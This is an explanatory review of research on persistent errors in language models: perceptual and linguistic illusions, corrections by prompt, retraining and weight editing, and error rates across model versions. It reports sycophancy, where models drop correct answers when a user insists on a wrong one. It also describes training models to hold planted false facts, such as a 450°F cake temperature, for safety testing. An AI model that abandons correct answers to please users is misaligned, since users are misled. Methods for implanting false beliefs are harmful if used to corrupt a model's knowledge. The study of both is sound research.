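| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 65.2% | 17.8% | 91.7% | 23.8% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |

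A model that called every pair equal would score 100% on the classic images and 0% on the altered ones, and GPT-5 comes close to that. But GPT-5 also missed about half of the real differences in the control images, which contained no illusion to recognize. The last column shows the drop on illusions divided by the drop on controls, which separates the two effects. For GPT-5 the ratio is 87.3/44.3 = 1.97, so the familiar figure roughly doubled the drop in score.

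Sun and colleagues attribute GPT-5's errors to memory overriding the image, Claude Opus 4.1's to competition between memory and the image, and the Qwen models' to weak vision. The figures for Qwen and GPT-5 fit this explanation reasonably well. Averages can mislead, however, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 both averaged 48.1% over classic and altered illusions with almost opposite patterns.

The results for changes of different sizes are harder to interpret. GPT-5's accuracy on control images fell from about 70% to 25% as the change grew larger, although a larger change should be easier to see.

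The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images by 64 percentage points but lowered it on classic images by 84. GPT-5 may have been able to detect the differences all along and begun reporting them because of the instruction, while also becoming susceptible to the real illusions. Or the instruction may simply have made it answer "different" far more often. Either way, one sentence in the prompt changed its answers drastically, whereas no instruction changes how the Müller-Lyer lines look to people.

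These findings also affect how to read Watanabe's results. In Watanabe's illusion images, the two lines or circles were always equal, so a model could answer the question about the physical fact correctly by recognizing the figure and saying "same". The images with a real difference of 10% were all controls, without the parts that cause the illusion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may well be able to spot unequal lines inside a Müller-Lyer figure, but showing this would require images with both unequal lines and arrowheads.

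### Illusions without pictures

If language models picked up human errors wholesale from human text, they should also be fooled by sentences that fool people. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine, but it is hard to say what it means. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" seems to mean that even minor injuries need care, but its literal meaning is the opposite.

Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested three kinds of such sentences on four older models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They used the probabilities each model assigned to sentences to check whether it rated the illusions as more acceptable than plainly bad sentences, as people do. The models did this more often for an illusion that depends on grammar than for the two quoted above, which depend on meaning. No model matched people consistently on all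 three. These models are too old to be good evidence about current ones, but the study shows that a model can learn from human writing without acquiring the same illusions as its writers.

Another human illusion is seeing a connection between unrelated facts. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with about 100 people on each of three tasks. In one task, participants read 26 statements about members of community A and 13 about members of community B, then chose a teammate from one of the communities. The share of statements describing good behavior was 69% for both communities (18 of 26 and nine of 13). People chose community B 46% of the time, and the models chose it 15% of the time on average. In a similar task about investing in one of two companies, people chose the smaller company 40% of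 the time and the models 31%.

The paper treats this as a stronger illusion than the human one, but a preference for the larger community is defensible. Suppose that, before reading anything, someone considers every rate of good behavior equally likely. After $g$ good and $b$ bad statements, the expected rate is

$$\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

which gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller. The advantage is tiny, but the task forces a choice, and a model that consistently acts on a tiny advantage will choose the larger community every time.

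The models' choices in one of the control tests are harder to defend. The larger community had a lower share of good behavior, with 16 good statements and eight bad ones, while the smaller community had nine good and four bad. The same formula favors the smaller community, by 66.7% to 65.4%, but GPT-4o chose it only 22% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 31%. The models seem to give too much weight to quantity, although the right choice is only slightly better in this case.

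In the third task, people and models rated how strongly two events were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the evidence was ambiguous. People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. The models' ratings did change with the evidence. GPT-5.2's rating was 6.2 for the ambiguous version, 2.6 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, and 7.0 when records confirmed one.

By Pylyshyn's criterion, these judgments are penetrable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning weakened the effect in two of the tasks, though the models remained more prone to it than people. In three small open models, Mai and colleagues also shifted the hidden states toward those produced by a reminder to consider uncertainty. The models then chose the smaller community 18 to 29 percentage points more often.

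### How far the comparison goes

The comparison works best for the confident errors that Simhi's group found in models that had the correct information. A person who answers "two" to the question about Moses likewise knows that it was Noah who took the animals onto the ark.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a weaker match for persistent model errors than it first appears. A person who has measured the lines no longer believes that one is longer, even though it still looks longer, and can report the appearance and the fact separately. A model with a persistent error keeps stating the falsehood as fact. Pylyshyn distinguishes illusions from the stubbornness of people who won't change their minds despite contrary evidence, and a model that repeats its error after a correction behaves more like those people.

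The name "semantic illusion" can also mislead. Kim and colleagues use it for an error that disappears under some rewording, whereas a perceptual illusion persists whatever the viewer is told. The name fits its older use, for questions like the one about Moses, where the error does depend on wording. The errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations persist under every wording tried, much as a perceptual illusion does, but there is no sign that the model encodes the right answer. An error that closely matched the Müller-Lyer case would have to persist even though the model encodes the right answer, and neither label covers that.

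Another difference is that developers can retrain a model and change any of its weights, whereas nobody can rewrite a person's early vision. Errors of the Moses type disappeared between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next. This shows that such errors are not fixed features of language models, but not that a developer can remove any particular error on demand.

People also largely share their illusions. In the experiments by Simhi's group, by contrast, two models made largely different errors on facts that both had learned. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on different versions of the same pictures. An error that one model makes and another avoids looks more like an accident of how a developer trained that model than an inherent consequence of processing language.

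Many human illusions are side effects of useful processes, and Ullman makes the general point that most illusions come from a system that gets most things right. For example, a leaf reflects different light at noon and at sunset, and the visual system corrects for this so that the leaf looks green both times. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* explains that the same correction makes people see false colors in some pictures. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, seems to have learned something similar. In an informal test with a new photograph of sashimi under a blue filter, it called the fish pink, as people do, although the pixels were not pink.

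Some errors in text fit this description. A model that gives the well-known answer to a familiar riddle is usually right, and one that builds package names by convention often names a real package. These cases support the argument that people should tolerate model errors as they tolerate illusions. Repeating a popular myth from the training text is different, because learning the myth doesn't help the model answer other questions correctly. Miscounted letters are an intermediate case, because the tokens that contribute to them are useful, but for saving computation rather than for accuracy.

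## What happens when a known error is corrected

A developer who knows that a model gives a wrong answer can try to correct it by stating the right answer in the prompt, training the model further on text that contains the right answer, or finding and overwriting the weights that produce the wrong one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried all three methods on Llama 3.3 70B in *Believe It or Not*, using the same set of facts. One fact was the usual temperature for baking a cake, which they tried to change from 350°F to 450°F.

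Since 350°F is correct, this experiment did the reverse of a correction and replaced a true belief with a false one. Safety researchers sometimes need a model with a false belief for their tests. The methods work the same way whichever answer is true, so the results are still a useful guide to corrections. But everything else the model has learned about cakes supports 350°F. A real correction would usually agree with the model's other knowledge and might hold better, unless the error is a myth that much of the training text repeats.

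### Errors with unusually high confidence

Some errors are probably harder to correct than others. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) identifies wrong answers in which a model has more confidence than in its average correct answer on the same set of questions. It calls these "delusions", after the psychiatric term for a false belief held with extraordinary conviction.

They measured confidence in five ways. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA, where it got 24.7% of the questions wrong. For the last column, they replaced each score with its rank among all the scores.

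| Measure of confidence | Errors above the threshold | Same, using ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| Agreement among samples | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| P(True) | 71.9% | 35.7% |
| Percentage stated with the answer | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Percentage stated afterward | 28.1% | 28.1% |

The share of delusions therefore depends heavily on the measure. P(True) gives such a high figure partly because its scores bunch near the top. Suppose nine correct answers score 0.99 and one scores 0.20. The mean is 0.91, so a wrong answer that scores 0.95 counts as a delusion, even though nine of the ten correct answers score higher.

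A more basic objection is that a threshold set at the mean confidence of correct answers will label some errors delusions in any model whose confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, about half of all errors would typically lie above the threshold. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, 12% of errors lie above the threshold for a measure with an AUROC of 0.8, and 23% for one with an AUROC of 0.7. The 23.4% for token probability is therefore about what a mediocre measure would produce even if no special class of error existed.

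Xu and colleagues tested whether delusions also behave differently by encouraging models to say "I don't know", first with prompts and then with training. For the training, they took 10,000 TriviaQA questions, replaced the model's wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the share of such examples. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are below. The last column is an estimate that assumes the paper's overall refusal rate covers all questions.

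| | Delusions refused | Other errors refused | Right answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 4% | 19% | 1–3% |
| Strictest prompt | 40% | 70% | about 33% |
| Training, 10% refusals | 22% | 44% | 5–8% |
| Training, 50% refusals | 73% | 91% | about 44% |
| Training, 90% refusals | 96% | 99% | about 91% |

The model refused delusions less often than other errors in every row, but it refused right answers less often still. A model that refused based only on its confidence would produce the same order, because the researchers identified delusions by their high confidence. The results show that the measure predicts behavior, but not that delusions are a separate kind of error. Showing that would require a jump in resistance at the threshold rather than a gradual rise. The training also taught the model no right answers, and it removed most of the delusions only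 by removing a large share of the correct answers too.

In another test, the researchers showed models their earlier answers and asked them to reconsider. The models stuck to delusions more often than to other errors. Checking answers against outside sources, such as retrieved documents, worked better, as a later section explains.

### Telling the model

A request to reconsider contains no new information, but it can still change an answer in either direction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not they were right. Let $a$ be the share of answers that were right at first, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the model then corrected, and $k$ the share of right answers that it dropped. The change in accuracy is

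$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Qwen3 4B's initial accuracy was 66%. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens before its final answer, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers but changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When it could write only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

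The challenge helps only if $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, which is 76% in the first case. So routinely asking "Are you sure?" is more likely to lower accuracy when the model is usually right. The models also gave their first answers without any reasoning, so much of the improvement could come from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge.

Dropping a right answer because a user objects is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight recent models for this with reasoning turned off. A scripted user insisted on a wrong answer three times. The models gave in on 1.3% of simple facts, but on 29.7% of logic puzzles in which refuting the user's answer required combining at least four clues.

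Most of these concessions came from models that did not have the right answer in the first place. Models gave in 3.5% of the time on puzzles they could reliably solve, compared with 35.5% on puzzles they could not solve. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, were also tested at maximum reasoning effort, and neither gave in on any reasoning problem. Models were less resistant in other tests. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% after a user asserted something false.

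Making a model less likely to abandon right answers could also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. Yang and colleagues couldn't test this on questions with known answers, because the user in their tests was always wrong. Lee found this trade-off in Qwen3 4B, at least when it answered without reasoning. Shifting the model's hidden states toward keeping its answer cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

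Whether a model corrects a mistake also depends on who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025) planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer in *Self-Correction Bench*. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of those in its own reply would have a "blind spot" of $1 - 28/80$, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%.

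The models had the ability to correct the error but did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Training on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced it by 76%.

A model has a blind spot when it misses errors in its own output that it would catch in a user's message. Tsui tested for this mostly with errors that the models would not have made themselves, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and failed to notice. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these when they appeared in the user's message. Systematic errors are of this second type, so the blind spot probably explains only a small part of why they persist.

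Users can get better corrections by saying what is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes a test on 1,000 naturalistic examples of flawed replies. A large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the user's feedback and 89% with it, and a small model improved from 26% to 53%. Even with feedback, the large model failed in about one case in nine.

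*Feedback Friction* (2025) describes a similar limit under nearly ideal conditions. The tested models still failed to correct some of their errors after receiving feedback from another model that had access to almost complete correct answers. The researchers ruled out overconfidence as an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with Xu's finding that confident errors resist reflection, although reflection without new information may work differently.

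Even when a correction in the prompt works, it changes less than it seems to. Slocum and colleagues had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and used the most effective one. Llama then generally applied the false facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven in the cake example. But it often went back to its original answer when a second model argued against the new one, or when it was told to answer from first principles.

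Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that when Qwen3 8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. They then trained it on documents about 10,000 invented facts. Each document began with its fact in a special tag. Afterward, the model treated new facts in the tag as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. A developer could use this training to make corrections in the prompt more effective, but the model would accept a false correction just as readily.

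Telling an ordinary model the right answer hides the error for only one conversation. The model's weights stay the same, so it returns to the old answer in the next conversation unless someone supplies the correction again.

### How one mistake leads to others

When an error is corrected during a conversation, the original mistake stays in the text the model reads when it writes its next answer. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, studied how earlier mistakes affect later parts of a single long answer. They gave more than 50 models tasks with exactly one correct answer, such as multiplying large matrices. When 15% of the items a model had written so far were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time.

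That figure alone doesn't show that one mistake causes the next, since difficult tasks produce errors throughout. The scoring also compares items by position, so skipping one item can make every later item count as wrong.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment on a simple task, replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). They changed some of the letters a model had already written, either spoiling correct ones or fixing wrong ones, and had it write the next letter again. More errors in the earlier text made the next letter more likely to be wrong, even though the right letter depends only on the input. The accuracy of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Spoiling correct letters also lowered the model's accuracy more than fixing wrong ones raised it.

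Longer answers separately reduced accuracy, but the effect was limited, with 95% of the decline occurring by about the 67th item. Long answers therefore fail largely because of the mistakes already in them. This suggests that starting a new conversation with the correct information may work better than disputing a wrong answer in the same conversation, although the experiment covered only one artificial task.

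Programming gives a clearer view of repeated correction, because a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) points out each error precisely. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust. In part of the data, the models received feedback and had up to two more attempts. The results for some common compilation errors were:

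| Error | Still there | Gone, but the program fails its tests | Program passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing public class (Java) | 2% | 84% | 14% |
| Missing import | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Undeclared variable | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Mismatched types | 34% | 59% | 8% |
| Ownership or lifetime error (Rust) | 34% | 54% | 13% |

After feedback, errors that need one local edit, such as adding a missing line, disappeared more often than errors that involve several parts of a program. But the most common outcome was that the reported error disappeared and the program still failed. Some of these programs presumably had other faults from the start, and others may have gained new ones during the repair.

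Crashes were harder to fix than compilation errors. After feedback, about two thirds of the programs that had crashed still crashed or no longer compiled, and fewer than one in ten passed all their tests. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers counted a crash as unfixed if the new program failed to run for any reason, but a compilation error as unfixed only if that same error remained.

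### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the weights, so its effects carry over to new conversations. Xu and colleagues used it to study how confident errors form. They trained models on questions and answers about fictional entities, which the models could not have encountered before. They varied the proportion of wrong answers from 0% to 100%, and how many of the wrong answers to a question were identical.

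The delusion rate rose with the proportion of wrong answers, and rose fastest when the wrong answers agreed. When they differed from one another, adding more could lower the rate, because no single wrong answer became dominant. This is direct evidence that repeating one falsehood in the training text produces a confident error, as the myth explanation predicts.

Some delusions appeared even when all the training answers were correct. For each one, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions that shared the same answer, so the model had apparently carried an answer over from one question to another. Removing such examples and retraining reduced delusions from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers. But the filter, as the paper describes it, would also remove the questions on which the delusions occurred. If the researchers tested only on the remaining questions, some of the improvement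 came from dropping the hard ones.

For the cake, Slocum and colleagues had a model write tens of thousands of documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated 450°F as the standard temperature. They trained Llama on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. This worked far better than prompting. For most of the facts tested, the retrained models used the new fact in practical tasks and in estimates only indirectly related to it, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. They also mostly kept to it through four rounds of argument with another model. A retrained version of Qwen3 32B mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, then chose 450°F anyway.

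If retraining can establish a false answer this firmly, it can probably establish a true one. The exceptions were false claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. The model could still give either answer, depending on the type of question. A correction could fail in the same way if the training text supported the error as strongly as it supports the inverse square law.

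The variety of the training text matters too. Slocum and colleagues found that training on many kinds of documents worked better than training on paraphrases of one description. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) likewise reports that models did better on related questions after learning facts through stories than after learning the same facts in isolation.

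Retraining can also damage other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether models could tell real names from fictional ones by comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability. Training on documents that state a truth might do less harm.

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the side effects of the opposite task, making a model forget something. They applied eight methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge to Llama 3 8B and tested it with more than 350,000 questions. All eight lowered accuracy on related topics, most of all on those closest to the target knowledge. Of the three repairs, only retraining often removes an error across different wordings and tasks, but a developer has to check that it hasn't caused new errors on related topics.

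### Editing the stored fact

Editing is meant to change one fact and nothing else. To locate the fact, researchers give the model a sentence such as "The usual temperature for baking a cake is" and add random noise to the numbers that represent the sentence's subject, until the model no longer produces the answer. They then restore the original hidden states one place at a time. If restoring one brings the answer back, that part of the network probably helps retrieve the fact. In the 2022 work that introduced ROME, an editing method, these places were mainly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.

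ROME and its successors treat a block of weights $W$ at such a place as a lookup table. A list of numbers $k$ represents the subject, and multiplying it by $W$ gives another list, $Wk$, which represents what the model has stored about it. The editor calculates the list $v^*$ that would make the model output the new answer, and then changes the weights. In simplified form, the change is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

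Now $W'k = v^*$, so the original sentence produces the new answer. For any other input $q$, the output moves by a fraction $(k^{\top}q)/(k^{\top}k)$ of the full change. A rewording that overlaps with the original by 90% gets 90% of the change, but with only 20% overlap the old answer may well remain. An unrelated fact that overlaps with $k$ changes too. AlphaEdit, a newer method, limits this damage by confining the update to directions that a sample of the model's existing knowledge doesn't use.

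The formula also suggests why implied facts are a problem. What a model has learned about bakery ovens or burnt cakes is probably stored under other subjects, so an edit to the cake's temperature hardly changes it. In the tests by Slocum and colleagues, AlphaEdit often established one aspect or consequence of a new fact but did not produce a coherent set of answers. AlphaEdit was at some disadvantage because it changes single statements, so the researchers had to break long descriptions into many of them.

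Editing has also done poorly at correcting real errors. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) describes a test on more than 6,000 false statements that models had made. The test checks whether an edited model answers the original question correctly, handles rewordings, handles implied facts, leaves unrelated facts unchanged, and keeps the new answer when challenged. Most editing methods had limited success on these five criteria.

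Earlier results looked better partly because of how researchers scored them. Many tests used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct answer so far and checks only whether it predicts the next token. Suppose the new answer is "Ruth Ellery" and the edited model would write "Edwin Marsh". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first name wrong, but the test then supplies "Ruth", and the model may earn half the points by predicting "Ellery". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method tested scored lower when the model had to write the whole answer itself, and that the weaker methods' scores dropped the most.

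An edited model can also give the new answer where it makes no sense. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes edits of the form "X is Y" and "X is not Y". After either edit, the model tended to complete both "X is" and "X is not" with Y. The edit had apparently linked X to Y without changing what the model could infer about X.

Recent results on implied facts are no better. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether the consequences of an edit follow while other facts about the same subject stay the same. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, with Qwen2.5 7B, ROME scored 0.15 out of 1, AlphaEdit 0.17 and WISE 0.14. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt, without changing the weights, scored 0.44. An edit therefore usually hides the error in wordings close to the one the editor used and leaves it in place elsewhere. It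 also creates another error if the new answer spreads to questions it doesn't fit.

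## Whether known errors survive into newer models

Developers rarely fix errors one at a time. Instead, they release a new version of the model, usually trained with more data and different methods. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. The old version may have gotten all 40 of those wrong too, or none of them, so the two error rates do not show how many known errors survived. Developers publish many error rates, but few studies follow particular errors from one version to the next.

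### Error rates in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page showed 2% and 9.4% later that day, and the original figures again by the next evening. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and set-up, which is about as large as Astra's whole rate. Either pair of figures shows a big improvement, but two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

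The figures for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model from October 2026, are much higher. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026), an article on a trade site, reports that the factual error rate on OpenAI's own benchmarks at low reasoning effort fell from 53.6%, presumably for the previous Terra model, to 16.7% for GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* describes the model as a significant step up on factuality, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on hallucinations and on cases that users flagged.

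Blake doesn't say which test produced the two figures. If the questions came from conversations in which users had reported a mistake, an error rate above 50% for the older model would be unsurprising, and neither figure would be a good guide to error rates in ordinary use. Blake still treats 16.7% as the lowest error rate that businesses should expect in practice.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in more than 40 fields and counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Leaving aside partly correct answers, its hallucination rate is

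$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{abstained}}$$

so questions that the model answers correctly don't enter into it. A post from June 2026, *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*, lists these rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 is wrong 86% of the time. For the slightly older GPT-5.4, Aigazine gives an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of about 89%. These figures imply that the model got about 45% of all questions wrong and declined only about 5%.

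The rate can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and declines 40, its rate is 50%. If its successor gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10, its rate is 75%. The rate is useful for judging how a model behaves when it doesn't know something, but a user who wants to know how many false answers to expect also needs the model's accuracy. All the models in the table predate the GPT-6 series, so the leading models of autumn 2026 may do better.

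### Why the rates differ so much

A long answer contains many claims, so a tester can count errors by claim or by answer. Aigazine reported the figures below, which come from OpenAI's tests on prompts that imitate ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

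If each of $n$ claims in an answer has an independent chance $p$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.8\%$ and seven claims, that is 5.5%, so the two columns could describe the same answers. Both rates rose between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell.

Access to web search also affects error rates. OpenAI's o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions discussed earlier. With browsing turned on, o4-mini and four other models had error rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on three other tests, according to a chart from OpenAI. Search can't explain all of the difference, because these three tests check the individual claims in long answers, and SimpleQA's developers deliberately chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

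Choosing questions in this way distorts comparisons between versions. Suppose two equally accurate models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 30 of those questions are the same. If a developer builds a test from the older model's 100 failures, the older model will get every question wrong and the newer one only 30, because the test leaves out the 70 questions that only the newer model gets wrong. A test built from the newer model's failures would make the older model look better by the same margin.

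OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of selection. The company built its main safety benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Those benchmarks measure unsafe responses, not false statements, but factual accuracy tests that developers build from past failures have the same problem. The system card also warns against comparing its scores with those in earlier cards, because the questions and graders change.

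### Fewer errors or fewer kinds of error

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, looked for groups of related errors. Their program starts with questions from existing benchmarks and has a language model write new ones, using web search and short computer programs to establish the right answers. At each step it either moves to a new topic or writes a variant of an earlier question. To decide which earlier question to build on, it gives each one the score

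$$\frac{E}{N} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of follow-up questions it has already tried from there, $E$ is how many of those the tested model got wrong, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the same count as $N$ for the question one step back, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term favors areas where the model often fails, and the right-hand term favors areas that the program has hardly explored. Afterward, the program groups failures with similar questions and similar mistakes. A selection of the results:

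| Model | Released | Wrong answers | Groups of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

The rates are high because the program is designed to find failures. Huang and colleagues take the drop from 16 groups to five as a sign that newer OpenAI models are eliminating entire categories of mistakes. But the number of groups can also drop because there are fewer failures to group. With 100 questions for each of four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed about 300 times, or 19 times per group, and GPT-5.2 failed about 114 times, or 23 times per group. The number of groups therefore fell roughly in line with the number of failures. In the Mistral family, the error rate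 fell by 30%, but the number of groups didn't fall.

The result for GPT-5.2 also depends on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 was the study's default question writer, so it was apparently tested on its own questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them instead, GPT-5.2 had 10 groups of errors, with an error rate of 32% on Claude's questions and 46% on Llama's. Presumably, a model is bad at writing questions about errors it can't recognize. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the number of groups depended much less on the writer (10 with GPT-5.2, 9 with Claude and 12 with Llama).

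Some of the answers counted as failures are probably correct. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers they checked to be correct. If the other 6.4% are wrong and GPT-5.2 answers those questions correctly, those questions account for about a fifth of its 29% error rate.

Because the program adapts its questions to each model, the study can't show that a particular error survived. Huang and colleagues link similar failures in successive versions and describe some weaknesses as persistent. But two failures on similar topics may be different mistakes, and the older model might have answered the newer model's question correctly.

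The researchers also trained two models on a mixture of discovered failures and questions that the models already got right. The models improved on error-prone questions, with the best results at 150 to 200 training examples, but performed about the same on ordinary benchmark questions. The training therefore doesn't seem to have made them more accurate in general.

### Medical mistakes, one version later

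Asking different models the same questions is a more direct test. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues had language models play doctor and patient while other models looked for the doctor's mistakes. In one conversation, the doctor proposed an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination raises the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding. Their program turned each mistake into a single question and put it to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

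At least one of the two models repeated the mistake in 3,390 of 7,010 cases (48%). The share ranged from 74% for patient safety and triage to 3% for lifestyle advice. These figures overstate how often each model repeats a mistake, because a case counted even if only one model failed, and when both answered correctly, the program could write a harder version of the question and try again. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the questions and accepted 215 (72%) as valid.

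The researchers then gave the accepted questions to 12 models. Three families included more than one version from 2025:

| Family | Correct answers, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 44%, GPT-5.1: 39%, GPT-5.2: 53% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 20%, Gemini 3 Pro: 32% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 25%, Grok 4.1: 32% |

The newest version did best in each family, but GPT-5.2, the best model overall, failed on almost half the questions. Part of the improvement at OpenAI and Google comes from how the questions were chosen, since each was included only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed it. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 even though this selection favored it. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 overall but worse on drug interactions, where it answered nine of 24 questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 14, though a difference of five questions could be chance.

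*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) describes individual mistakes in enough detail to follow them. A neurosurgeon played the patient in ten invented cases, and each model acted as the doctor, asking up to 20 questions and then choosing tests and treatments one at a time. The researchers tested nine models in October 2025 and nine newer ones in June 2026. Hallucinations fell from 27 in the first group to six in the second, and critical mistakes, which could directly threaten the patient's life, fell from 14 to three.

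Four of the newer models are successors of models in the earlier round. Several of their mistakes involve t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots.

| Models | Critical mistakes in 2025 | Critical mistakes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 | t-PA without confirming laboratory results | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Western dose of t-PA | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No examination of the neck arteries | Emergency surgery with little reason for it |
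| Kimi K2, Kimi K2.6 | t-PA without confirming laboratory results; t-PA in two cases where it was inappropriate | Western dose of t-PA |

No successor repeated an earlier mistake from its own model family (there were six), but two of the four successors made a new mistake. This is weak evidence that the old errors are gone, because each model went through each case only once, and an error that a model makes half the time has an even chance of not appearing in a single run.

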